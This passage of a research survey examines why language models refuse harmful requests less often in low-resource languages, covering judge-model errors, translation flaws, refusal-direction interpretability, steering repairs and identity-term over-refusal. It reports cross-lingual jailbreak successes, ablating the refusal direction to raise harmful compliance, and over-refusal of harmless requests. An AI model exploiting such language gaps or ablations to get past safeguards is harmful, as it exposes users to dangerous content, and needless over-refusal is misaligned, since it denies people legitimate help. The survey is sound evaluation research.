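#### What better comprehension might change

A deflection is weak evidence of what a model would do if it understood the request. Grok 3 deflected about half of the newly written Amharic requests, while its successor, Grok 4.3, deflected 27%. Refusals rose by 17 percentage points and harmful answers by 5. Mixing English into the African-language requests also reduced deflections and, on average, slightly reduced harmful answers, so the models must have refused more often. Better comprehension seems to increase refusals more than harmful answers, at least in these models.

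### When the judge misreads the response

These figures all depend on how well GPT-4.1, the judge, reads seven African languages. To check this, three native speakers of each language except isiXhosa labelled five models' responses to the same 50 harmful requests. GPT-4.1 matched their majority label 65.1% of the time, ranging from 79.8% in Swahili to 57.0% in Amharic, which has its own script. The more recent judges Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5 did only a little better, at 69.5% and 68.2%.

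The judge's errors may well have made the models look safer than they were. The native speakers labelled 25.7% of GPT-5.2's answers to these requests harmful, while the judge's average for GPT-5.2 in the African languages was no higher than about 13% on any of the three sets. The 50 requests may have been harder than most, but that would have to explain a roughly twofold difference. The native speakers labelled no English responses, so the effect of the judge's errors on the gap with English is unknown.

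#### The institutes' joint test

AI safety institutes and government offices ran into the same difficulty when they jointly tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in the period up to February 2025. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested the models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. The requests concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks.

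*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two models but does not identify which model produced which results. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with both models staying within about 10 to 15 points of their English results. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In the comparison between Korean and English, 98 attacks succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English.

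"Acceptable" was supposed to mean both safe and relevant, but the Telugu reviewer marked many responses as harmless because they had nothing to do with the request. So even where results differed little from English, the model may sometimes have failed to understand the request.

The institutes also compared a model judge with their human reviewers. The two disagreed on more than 5% of evaluations in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). Japanese and Mandarin both have plenty of online text, so the amount of text available in a language is a poor guide to how well a judge will do. The real disagreement could be larger, because reviewers could see the judge's verdicts while they worked.

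#### How judge errors distort a refusal gap

Suppose a judge recognises a share s of true refusals and wrongly labels a share f of other responses as refusals. If the true refusal rate is R, the measured rate will be:

Measured rate = s × R + f × (1 − R)

The Japanese study reported enough detail to calculate s and f. Human reviewers counted 152 refusals among one model's 400 responses to a set of crime, privacy and intellectual-property requests. The judge found 67 of them and added no false ones, so s was 44% and f was zero. It therefore measured a refusal rate of 17% when the true rate was 38%. If the model had refused equally often in English, and the judge had classified the English responses perfectly, the study would still have reported a refusal gap of 21 points. For the other model, the judge found 150 of 224 refusals, or 67%, so a correction calculated for one model can't safely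 be applied to another.

The judge can undercount or overcount refusals, depending on the language. In Farsi, refusals often began with an explanation, and the judge tended to miss them unless they came at the start of the response. In Swahili, it counted considerably more refusals than the human reviewers did. These errors could exaggerate a gap between English and Farsi and hide one between English and Swahili.

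Harmful compliance may be even harder to judge. In the first Japanese example, the judge caught 41 of the 81 responses that reviewers found unacceptable. Across languages, the most common cause of disagreement was a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) audited 185 responses in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* and similarly found that two judges agreed with people more often about refusal than about harmful compliance.

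Even so, many researchers rely on one model judge and tend to trust its verdicts too much. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found this in a review of 33 papers that used model judges for several languages or for low-resource ones.

### When the translation changes the request

Even if a judge reads every response correctly, a translation that changes the request can create a false gap between languages. In the joint test, an English request to "forge" handwriting became a Malay request to "copy" it. A model that refuses to forge and agrees to copy has behaved consistently, but the Malay answer would count as a failure to refuse. Garbled translations can instead lower the number of harmful answers, because a model can't comply with a harmful request that no longer makes sense.

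Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to work out how much translation matters. They collected 1.9 million responses to the MultiJail requests in ten languages from 61 model configurations (16 models, most of them at several sampling settings). They then fitted a model from educational testing, where statisticians use it to find exam questions that are unfairly hard for one group:

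P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

Here σ converts a score into a probability. For language model j, θ is its general safety and δ is its adjustment for language L. For request i, β is its difficulty in English and α is how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. The term γ is the general difficulty of language L, and τ is the extra difficulty specific to request i in that language, which is where a bad translation should show up.

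Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it mattered much more for a few extreme cases. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", and another turned drugging a drink into stealing it. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found notable problems in 11% of the translations they rated, even though MultiJail is supposed to consist of native translations. So translation errors probably don't explain the average gap in a large test, but they can easily mislead someone who looks at individual requests or uses a small set.

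Translation errors and scoring details can matter far more in other kinds of test. When Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) corrected both in a widely used mathematics test, most of the gap between languages disappeared (*Mind the Gap... or Not?*).

Zhang and colleagues also found that 22 of the 61 configurations, including every version of Grok they tested, gave harmful answers most often in English. Averaged over its configurations, Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers had another model check Grok's safe responses for signs of incomprehension, and it found them in only 2.2%, too few for poorer understanding of Bengali to explain the difference. A check by native speakers would be more convincing, given how often judges misread African languages, but the researchers read 300 pairs of requests and responses themselves and found the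 labels correct.

### What a sound comparison needs

The errors described above suggest what researchers should measure:

- The same harmful requests in every language, along with matched harmless ones. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) also recommends shared source requests and separate scores for harmful requests and over-refusal.
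- All four outcomes, for each model and language. It also helps to give refusals as a share of the responses that weren't deflections, R / (1 − D). In TukaBench's overall averages this is 83.2% in English and 78.5% in the African languages, so the gap shrinks from 15.4 points to 4.7. This figure can't replace the full breakdown, because the requests a model understands in Yoruba may not be typical of the whole set.
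- The judge's error rates in each language, including English, with native speakers who can't see its verdicts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), guidance from an industry body, likewise advises developers to validate judges separately for each language and to avoid a single overall score.
- The quality of the translations. For *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), researchers scored every translated request automatically, had native speakers check translations, and judged the responses again after translating them back into English. Back-translation is less useful for spotting deflections, since translation software may turn incoherent text into fluent English.
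- Several responses to each request. Zhang and colleagues collected ten per request and found that models were less consistent in low-resource languages. The joint test relied on one.

TukaBench includes shared requests, a set of harmless requests and native-speaker labels, but its human check did not cover English or the harmless requests. Its most surprising result, that models refused nearly half of the harmless requests in English, therefore depends entirely on the judge's labels.

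## Whether models fail to recognise harm or fail to act on it

Poor comprehension accounts for many of the refusals that disappear in low-resource languages, but not for all of them. GPT-4o Mini understood most of the Yoruba requests that Anyanwu and colleagues gave it and still refused almost none. The usual explanation for such cases is an argument about training:

1. Safety examples are mostly in English.
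2. Language ability spreads further than safety training does. A model picks up Swahili from pretraining text, and once it can follow instructions in English it will often follow them in Swahili too.
3. So there are languages in which the model can answer a harmful request but has not learned to refuse it.

The evidence on safety examples is indirect but consistent. The claim about language ability is less certain, at least for small models. Aziz and colleagues tested three small models on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 26.2% and 28.0% in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The highest score among the three models was 34.5%, by Llama-3.1-8B in Swahili. Either these models have very little ability in the four languages or the exam understated their ability.

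The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that refusals learned in English don't carry over to other languages. Sometimes they seem to, as when Gemma-2-9B refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili. If the argument were right, English should also be the safest language, but in tests by Zhang and colleagues it wasn't for Grok, DeepSeek and some versions of Claude. On a second set of requests, it wasn't for 22 of 53 model configurations. The researchers can't yet explain why.

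Where the argument does hold, it leaves open what the model failed to learn. The model might not distinguish a request for a poison recipe in Khmer from a request for any other recipe, or it might recognise the request as harmful but still not refuse. The response is the same in both cases, but the fix might differ. A model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Khmer has to learn the difference, while one that already can might need only a small adjustment.

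To find out whether a model fails to recognise harm or fails to act on it, researchers examine the numbers it computes while processing a request. Here, "recognise" means that these numbers differ between harmful and harmless requests in a way the model could use.

### Harmfulness as a direction

For every token a model reads, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and the difference between two points gives a direction. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed, using English prompts, that a single direction strongly influences whether a model refuses.

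To find this refusal direction, researchers give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They record the activations at one layer, usually at a token near the end of the prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Dividing r by its length gives a direction v of length 1. The harmfulness score of a new request x is the projection of its activation h(x) onto that direction:

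s(x) = h(x) · v

Adding some of the direction to the model's activations while it runs makes refusals more likely, even for harmless requests, and weakening the direction makes them less likely.

The usual measure of how well the scores separate the two kinds of request is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

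AUC = P(s(harmful) > s(harmless))

The AUC is 0.5 if the scores carry no information about harm and 1 if they perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A high AUC doesn't guarantee refusals. Suppose the model refuses any request that scores above 6, and that in English harmful requests score about 10 and harmless ones about 2. If harmful requests in Khmer score about 5 and harmless ones about −1, the AUC in Khmer is still 1, but the model refuses no Khmer requests.

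A model refuses nearly all plainly harmful English requests, so the difference between the averages captures harmfulness and refusal together. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by examining harmful requests that three open models had accepted and harmless ones that they had refused. At the last token of the user's request, these mistakes grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the fixed formatting text that follows every request, they grouped by whether the model refused. So a model can represent a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it, even in English. Most of the multilingual studies take their direction from the end of the prompt, where by this account it should reflect refusal more than harmfulness.

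### A direction that many languages share

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, built PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless English requests with machine translations into 13 other languages. They call a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Of the 14 languages, only Yoruba clearly fell short of that standard.

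Weakening the English refusal direction in a range of open models sharply increased compliance with harmful requests in every language. Weakening directions taken from German, Chinese and Thai had much the same effect, with compliance in the other safety-aligned languages reaching roughly 90% or more. The directions were also nearly parallel. These models therefore seem to use one refusal mechanism for many languages.

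That makes the Yoruba result harder to explain. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared direction exists but that harmful and harmless requests lie too close together in languages other than English. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each request, let a be its average distance to requests of its own kind and b its average distance to the other kind:

Silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

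Averaged over all requests, a higher score means clearer separation. The table gives this score, with the compliance rate on harmful requests in brackets. (Compliance here means any response the classifier did not count as a refusal, so it may include garbled text.)

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 (1.9%) | 0.22 (3.5%) | 0.23 (11.9%) | 0.32 (82.9%) |
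| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 (9.6%) | 0.24 (13.5%) | 0.20 (14.9%) | 0.29 (74.0%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 (0.4%) | 0.29 (1.4%) | 0.28 (3.1%) | 0.23 (56.6%) |

Harmful and harmless requests are most clearly separated in English in all three models. But in Llama and Qwen, they are further apart in Yoruba than in German or Chinese, even though those models refuse far less often in Yoruba. Weak separation therefore can't be the main reason for the lower refusal rate in Yoruba in those two models. It could be in Gemma, although the differences there are small.

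### Good separation without refusal

Aziz and colleagues tested this more directly. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl. Ten have more than 1%, seven have between 0.1% and 1%, and six have less than 0.1%: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The table shows the harmful refusal rate in each group.

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
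|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The models refused harmless requests much less often, at about 1% in the high-resource languages and 10% in the low-resource ones. A language's web share only roughly predicts its refusal rate. Llama refused 76.6% of harmful requests in Hebrew but 57.0% in Japanese, even though Japanese is in the high-resource group and Hebrew is not.

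The researchers then computed a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all 23. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance even in the worst cases. Some languages with a high AUC had low refusal rates, so the models' activations contained information about harm that the models were not using to refuse.

Harmful requests in low-resource languages still tended to score higher than harmless ones, but lower than harmful requests in high-resource languages, as in the invented Khmer example. Adding the direction to Qwen's activations restored refusals in the low-resource languages, but the researchers had to add more of it than in the high-resource ones. Qwen did not refuse some requests however much they added.

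A downward shift would also fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that closed models' answers to the same request varied more in low-resource languages. If a request is near the point at which a model starts to refuse, small random differences can determine whether it refuses. This evidence is only suggestive, because only the developers can inspect those models' activations.

The AUC figures are based on harmful and harmless requests that differ in subject and style as well as in harm. PolyRefuse takes the harmful ones from tests such as AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. A direction that responded to words like "bomb" and "hack" would separate the two sets well, but might misclassify a harmless question about bombs in a history lesson. A high AUC here therefore shows that something related to harm survives translation, but not that the model can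 judge a borderline request in Khmer.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, used better-matched material, pairing each harmful request with a similar harmless one. They studied Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and Indian languages, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle layers, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. The signal was stronger in English, where the distance between the harmful and harmless averages was 37.4, compared with between 22 and 25 in the other languages. The smaller distances resemble the lower scores that Aziz and colleagues found.

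The internal change that accompanied a refusal came later and was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. In the middle layers, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also among the top ten in each Indian language, but by the last layer the overlap had fallen to two or fewer. Recognition seems to be shared across languages in this model, while refusal depends on parts that are more specific to each language. The model was built for these languages, so the result may not hold for Yoruba or Khmer.

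### A repair that uses 64 examples

If harmful requests merely score too low, it may be enough to adjust the threshold for each language. Aziz and colleagues built what they call a few-shot latent gate to do this. Unlike training on multilingual safety data, it leaves the model's weights unchanged:

1. They compute a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages and record each request's position along the ten dimensions these directions span.
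2. They train a simple classifier on those positions to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The training data come from the high-resource languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.
3. While the model generates its response, the gate adds the high-resource harmfulness direction if the classifier labelled the request harmful, and takes it away if the label was harmless.

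The amount added is the upper quartile of harmful scores minus the lower quartile of harmless scores, both from the high-resource languages. This pushes a low-scoring request into the range where the model normally refuses.

The next table gives selectivity, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

| Model | Unmodified | Gate, high-resource data only | Gate, with 64 target-language examples |
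|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

The gate improved Qwen and Gemma without any examples in the target language, but it made Llama worse until it had such examples, so the size of the shift evidently differs between models. Calibration on one low-resource language also transferred to others, almost perfectly in Gemma and much less in Llama.

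The researchers compared the gate with two existing steering methods, which they adapted to use the same data. The better of these, CAST, reached a selectivity of 33.6, no improvement on the unmodified models' average of 34.0. The comparison therefore makes the gate look more impressive than it is, and its gain of about 20 points over the unmodified models is a fairer measure. With the gate, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. Selectivity in the high-resource languages averages about 87, so the gate closed roughly two-fifths of the gap with those languages.

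The gate's benefits were uneven. In Yoruba, where Qwen already refused harmless requests nearly as often as harmful ones, the repaired model still refused 48.6% of the harmless ones. Scores on Global-MMLU hardly changed, which the researchers take as a sign that the gate preserves the models' usefulness. But those scores were already close to chance, so they could not have fallen much.

The gate also increased refusals of harmful requests unlike its training material. IndoSafety contains harmful requests in Indonesian and three regional languages, many of them about local religious, ethnic and political matters. The models refused 6.0% to 16.2% of these requests without the gate and 60.4% to 88.7% with it.

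#### The failures that remained

A harmful request can get past the gate if the classifier labels it harmless, or if the model still doesn't refuse after the gate adds the harmfulness direction. The table shows each failure as a share of all harmful requests in the six low-resource languages.

| Model | Refused | Not refused: classifier missed the harm | Not refused: direction added without effect |
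|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.7% | 12.0% | 25.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.8% | 8.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 25.9% | 26.2% |

In nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures, the classifier missed the harmful request. This is consistent with the model failing to recognise some harmful requests, although a better classifier might have found a signal that this one missed. Two-thirds of Qwen's failures, and half of Llama's, happened after the gate had identified the harm and added the direction. In Amharic, the classifier correctly labelled 83.6% of harmful requests for Qwen, but the model still didn't refuse most of those.

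Both explanations therefore have support, and the balance between them varies by model. The study's title calls these "action failures, not representation failures", but the results are less one-sided.

A third possibility is that, on the requests where the gate had no effect, the model may write Amharic too poorly to produce a clear refusal. Aziz and colleagues sorted responses only into refusals and non-refusals, so they can't separate incoherent replies from harmful answers.

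### Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, noted that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the original PolyRefuse. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian written in Cyrillic), and repeated the earlier analysis on Qwen2.5-14B. Compliance again means any response that isn't a refusal.

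| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | Silhouette score | Compliance after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | not given |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | not given |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

In this model, unlike the smaller Qwen and Llama, the languages with poor separation are also the ones with few refusals. This fits the view that the model fails to recognise harm in those languages.

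Ivanova also tested whether each language's refusal direction affected the others. The English direction had strong effects everywhere, and the Belarusian one had strong effects everywhere except in Bashkir. The Bashkir direction barely affected English, where weakening it changed compliance by one percentage point. Because compliance in Bashkir and Tajik was already close to 100%, Ivanova expressed each change as a share of the room that was left:

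Normalised effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language. But by this formula, the Tajik direction had an effect of about 0.30 on English and 0.63 on Belarusian, which is weaker than the English direction's effect but well above zero.

The method may partly explain the poor transfer. Wang and colleagues computed each direction only from harmful requests that the model already leaned towards refusing. If Ivanova kept this step, few Tajik requests would have qualified, making the average noisy. The translations may also be unreliable, because Ivanova checked them using Russian, Turkish and Persian, which is a reasonable check for Belarusian and Tajik but a weak one for Bashkir.

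#### Whether this contradicts the 23-language study

The two studies' findings mostly don't conflict, because the researchers tested different things. Aziz and colleagues tested whether a direction from well-resourced languages could rank requests in poorly resourced ones. Ivanova tested whether directions from poorly resourced languages had any influence in other languages. The first can succeed even if the second fails.

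To see how, let r be the difference between the harmful and harmless averages in some language, v the high-resource direction, and σ the spread of scores along v. The separation between the two kinds of request, measured in units of that spread, is:

d = (length of r) × cos(r, v) / σ

If the scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of request, then AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose r is 20 times as long as σ and its cosine with v is only 0.1. Then d is 2 and the AUC is 0.92. The language's own direction is almost at right angles to v, so it would transfer badly, but v still separates harmful from harmless requests in that language.

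Bashkir seems to be a worse case. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with the English one, which by the same calculation would put the AUC slightly below chance. The two directions were more similar in later layers, so some signal exists, but not where the model's English refusals use it. Good separation in Sinhala or Khmer therefore doesn't guarantee good separation in Bashkir.

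A sharper conflict comes from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and calculated how much of the English gap between harmful and harmless requests survives in each language:

Retained component = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

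The result was below 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27.3%. Several values were negative, including −7.4% for Amharic in Llama and about −1% for both Amharic and Swahili in Qwen2.5. A negative value means that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones, which would normally give an AUC below 0.5. Aziz and colleagues found AUCs well above 0.5 for the same two languages, in models of similar size from the same families.

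The two results can't both hold for the same requests at the same layer. The difference could come from the layer, since Oppong and colleagues took their main figures from layer 16 in every model, while Aziz and colleagues chose a layer for each model. It could also come from the requests, since Oppong and colleagues used questions from the Do-Not-Answer dataset, with corrections by native speakers, and these may be harder to tell from harmless questions than AdvBench requests are. They also warn that Amharic text breaks into so many tokens that this alone may distort the activations. Running both analyses on one set of requests would show which of these matters.

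Oppong and colleagues argue that the models encode harmful concepts in these languages but don't pass them on to the refusal mechanism. Their main evidence is that literal translations and culturally adapted versions of a harmful request shifted activations by nearly the same amount. This shows that the models processed the two versions similarly, but they might have done so without representing either as harmful.

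#### Failures on particular requests

Models can also recognise harm in some requests and miss it in others within a single language. Zhang and colleagues identified requests that were unusually hard for models to handle safely in one particular language. Many of these concerned theft, property crime and weapons, and fewer concerned abstract harms such as discrimination.

Native speakers then examined 30 of the most extreme cases in which the translation was perfect. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as an American racial slur that means little in the other language or wording that sounds less threatening in it. The sample is small, and the researchers treat culture as a plausible contributor to a few extreme cases. But a model that refuses most harmful requests in Thai and misses one because the threat is unclear in that language has a different problem from a model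 that refuses almost nothing.

### Refusal centroid drift

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, uses the term "refusal centroid drift" for the hypothesis that harmful requests in low-resource languages end up in the wrong part of a model's internal space. On this hypothesis, safety training ties refusal to a region of activations typical of harmful English requests, whose centre is the centroid. Harmful requests in other languages land further from this centre, and the further they land, the less often the model refuses.

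Faruna's first test did not measure activations. It defined drift by refusal rates:

Drift = 1 − (refusal rate in the language / refusal rate in English)

By this definition, drift is the refusal gap expressed as a proportion, so it can't explain the gap. In January 2026, Faruna tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 14 harmful requests in each language.

| Language | Refusal rate | Published drift | Drift by the formula |
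|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yoruba | about 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | about 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | about 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | about 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The published values are differences between the refusal rates, although the formula calls for ratios. The design has more serious problems. The English requests were blunt, while the others were framed in local settings, such as a royal adviser's speech or a record of traditional medicine. A model might also comply if the English requests were framed this way. The scoring counted a reply as a refusal if it contained an English phrase such as "I cannot" or had fewer than 20 words, so it would have missed many longer refusals written in Yoruba or Hausa. Fourteen requests are also too few to rank four languages.

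*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026), a follow-up paper, measured how far a model's activations on harmful requests drift from English to other languages. Drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the average activation on harmful English requests and the average on harmful requests in the other language. The results for Llama-3-8B count against the hypothesis. Arabic had a drift of 0.90, nearly the highest of the six languages, yet the model refused 90% of harmful Arabic requests. Yoruba and Swahili both had a drift of 0.95, but the model refused 14% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 46% in Swahili. Igbo had the lowest drift, 0.41, but a refusal rate of only 30%.

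This version of drift probably measures the wrong thing, because it compares harmful requests in two languages without subtracting the harmless ones. It therefore includes every difference between Arabic and English text, including script and vocabulary. A model can represent two languages in quite different regions and still separate harmful from harmless requests along the same direction in both.

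### What happens when researchers push a model to refuse

Steering experiments can also help tell the two explanations apart, provided they include harmless requests. Adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse almost anything, so a rise in refusals of harmful requests proves little by itself. When Ivanova added the English direction, compliance with harmful requests in Bashkir fell from 88% to 41%, but without a matching result for harmless requests, it's unclear whether the model was responding to harm. If adding the direction makes a model refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones, the model must already have distinguished between them.

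Kompella and Mahajan took harmful requests in Indian languages that Sarvam-30B had answered, and added the harmfulness direction at every step as the model wrote a new response. The model then refused 65% of them. With the same addition, it refused only 4% of harmless requests. Adding a random direction of equal size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. They also halved the output of a component in the last layer that worked against refusal, which recovered 54% of the missing refusals. With this change, the model refused one of 35 harmless requests and became slightly less fluent. Amplifying the components that promoted refusal mostly damaged the text.

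Faruna used an English direction to steer four open models in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The method raises any request whose score is below a chosen minimum α up to that minimum:

h′ = h + max(0, α − h · v) × v

In Mistral-7B, this increased refusals of harmful requests in Igala by 75 percentage points, while the model refused 6% of harmless requests. Igala has about two million speakers and very little text online, so this is some of the best evidence that a model can still recognise harm in a very poorly resourced language. Other combinations of model and language were much less selective. In Hausa, Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of harmful requests rose by 51 points, but it also refused half of the harmless ones. Llama-3-8B refused every harmless request in several languages. The largest gains, of 96 to 100 points, came from Llama-3.1-70B, for which Faruna has no results on harmless requests.

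All of these figures warrant caution. A manual check of 128 responses found that many "refusals" by the smaller models were statements that the model was unsure of the language. Some of the numbers for Llama-3-8B are impossible. In Igbo, a gain of 80 points on top of a 30% refusal rate would make 110%. Faruna also reports that steering made refusals rarer in Arabic and concludes that Arabic has an incompatible internal geometry. The baseline refusal rate behind that claim is doubtful, because Faruna measured 11% for Qwen2.5-7B in Arabic, while Aziz and colleagues measured 82.5% for the same model. Different requests could explain some of that difference, but it seems at least as likely that Faruna's scoring missed Arabic refusals.

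## Refusals that depend on which group a request names

Researchers find a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. The direction can reflect any difference between the two sets, including which groups the requests mention. Requests for abusive text often name a religion, a nationality or a sexual orientation, so a model that learns to refuse them may also learn to treat the name as a sign of harm.

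That could have two effects, which researchers can measure by changing only the group that a request names:

Identity-term over-refusal = P(refusal | harmless request naming group A) − P(refusal | same request naming group B)

Selective refusal = P(refusal | harmful request about group A) − P(refusal | same request about group B)

The gap in refusal rates between groups should be zero for both harmless and harmful requests. A good model writes a wedding toast for any couple, and it refuses to write that people of a given nationality don't deserve schooling, whichever nationality the request names.

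A single shortcut could make a model refuse both harmless and harmful requests about a group more often. If naming group A slightly raises the harmfulness score of every request, some harmless requests about A will cross the model's refusal threshold, and so will some harmful requests that it would have answered about group B. Members of group A would then get better protection from abuse but worse service.

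### The shortcut in toxicity classifiers

The problem appeared in toxicity classifiers, programs that score how abusive a comment is, before it appeared in chatbots. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) described a classifier they had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

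The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the researchers' test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same was true of the training set, Bayes' rule gives:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 3% × 9.6% / 0.5% ≈ 58%

A classifier that relied only on this word would therefore usually be right to flag a comment containing it, but would wrongly flag about four in ten such comments.

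Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the over-represented terms harmlessly. The AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on simple sentences that differed only in the identity term. Adding the same number of random passages instead lowered it to 0.946, so the choice of examples mattered more than the amount of text.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compared two versions of Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, and found that the bias had shrunk in the newer one but not disappeared. This bias later affected work on language models. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that 4.1% of the model outputs that Perspective flagged mentioned the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all outputs. One of the researchers read 50 outputs and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and the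 rest unclear. For a model trained on text from which a classifier had removed toxic passages, the share of flagged outputs mentioning "gay" rose to 30.2%, probably because filtering had removed much of the real abuse and left more of the classifier's mistakes.

### How safety examples can teach it

Xue and colleagues found that safety tuning can teach a model to refuse in response to harmless cues that appear in harmful requests. A group's name could become such a cue. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) examined Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a public collection of human preferences that developers have used to train more than 200 models. Crowdworkers produced one part of the dataset by asking a model for help and the other by trying to provoke harmful responses. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the part meant to provoke harm, while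 "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in the part made up of requests for help.

To find out what models learn from this, the researchers tuned GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, three older models without extensive safety training. They then took 50 prompts about discrimination from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, and inserted each of 50 identity terms into every prompt. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts that named African Americans and 88% of those that named Hispanic people. It refused 20% of those that used "older" and 30% of those that used "young".

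The researchers also trained a version without any example whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms. Refusals of safe prompts then fell for almost every group. This supports the idea of a learned shortcut, but the evidence is limited because the filtered GPT-2 also refused fewer unsafe prompts. On the standard XSTest, its refusal rate fell from 33.7% to 23.2% for safe prompts and from 61.2% to 49.2% for unsafe ones. The gap between the two rates hardly changed, going from 27.5 to 26.0 points. Pythia's over-refusal rate on the same test rose slightly after filtering.

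Some of the responses counted as refusals may also have been expressions of confusion. Chehbouni and colleagues labelled a sample of the responses that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful. Only 11.8% were good refusals or helpful explanations, and 44.5% were failures such as nonsense or statements that the model did not understand. The tuned models picked up phrases like "I'm so sorry I don't understand", and the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The difference between 92% and 20% is too large to dismiss for this reason, but part of it may come from how often the models produced a stock apology.

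### An audit of 21 open models

Al Hasan and Biswas looked for uneven treatment in finished models. They gave 21 open models English prompts from four test sets, collecting more than 7.1 million responses:

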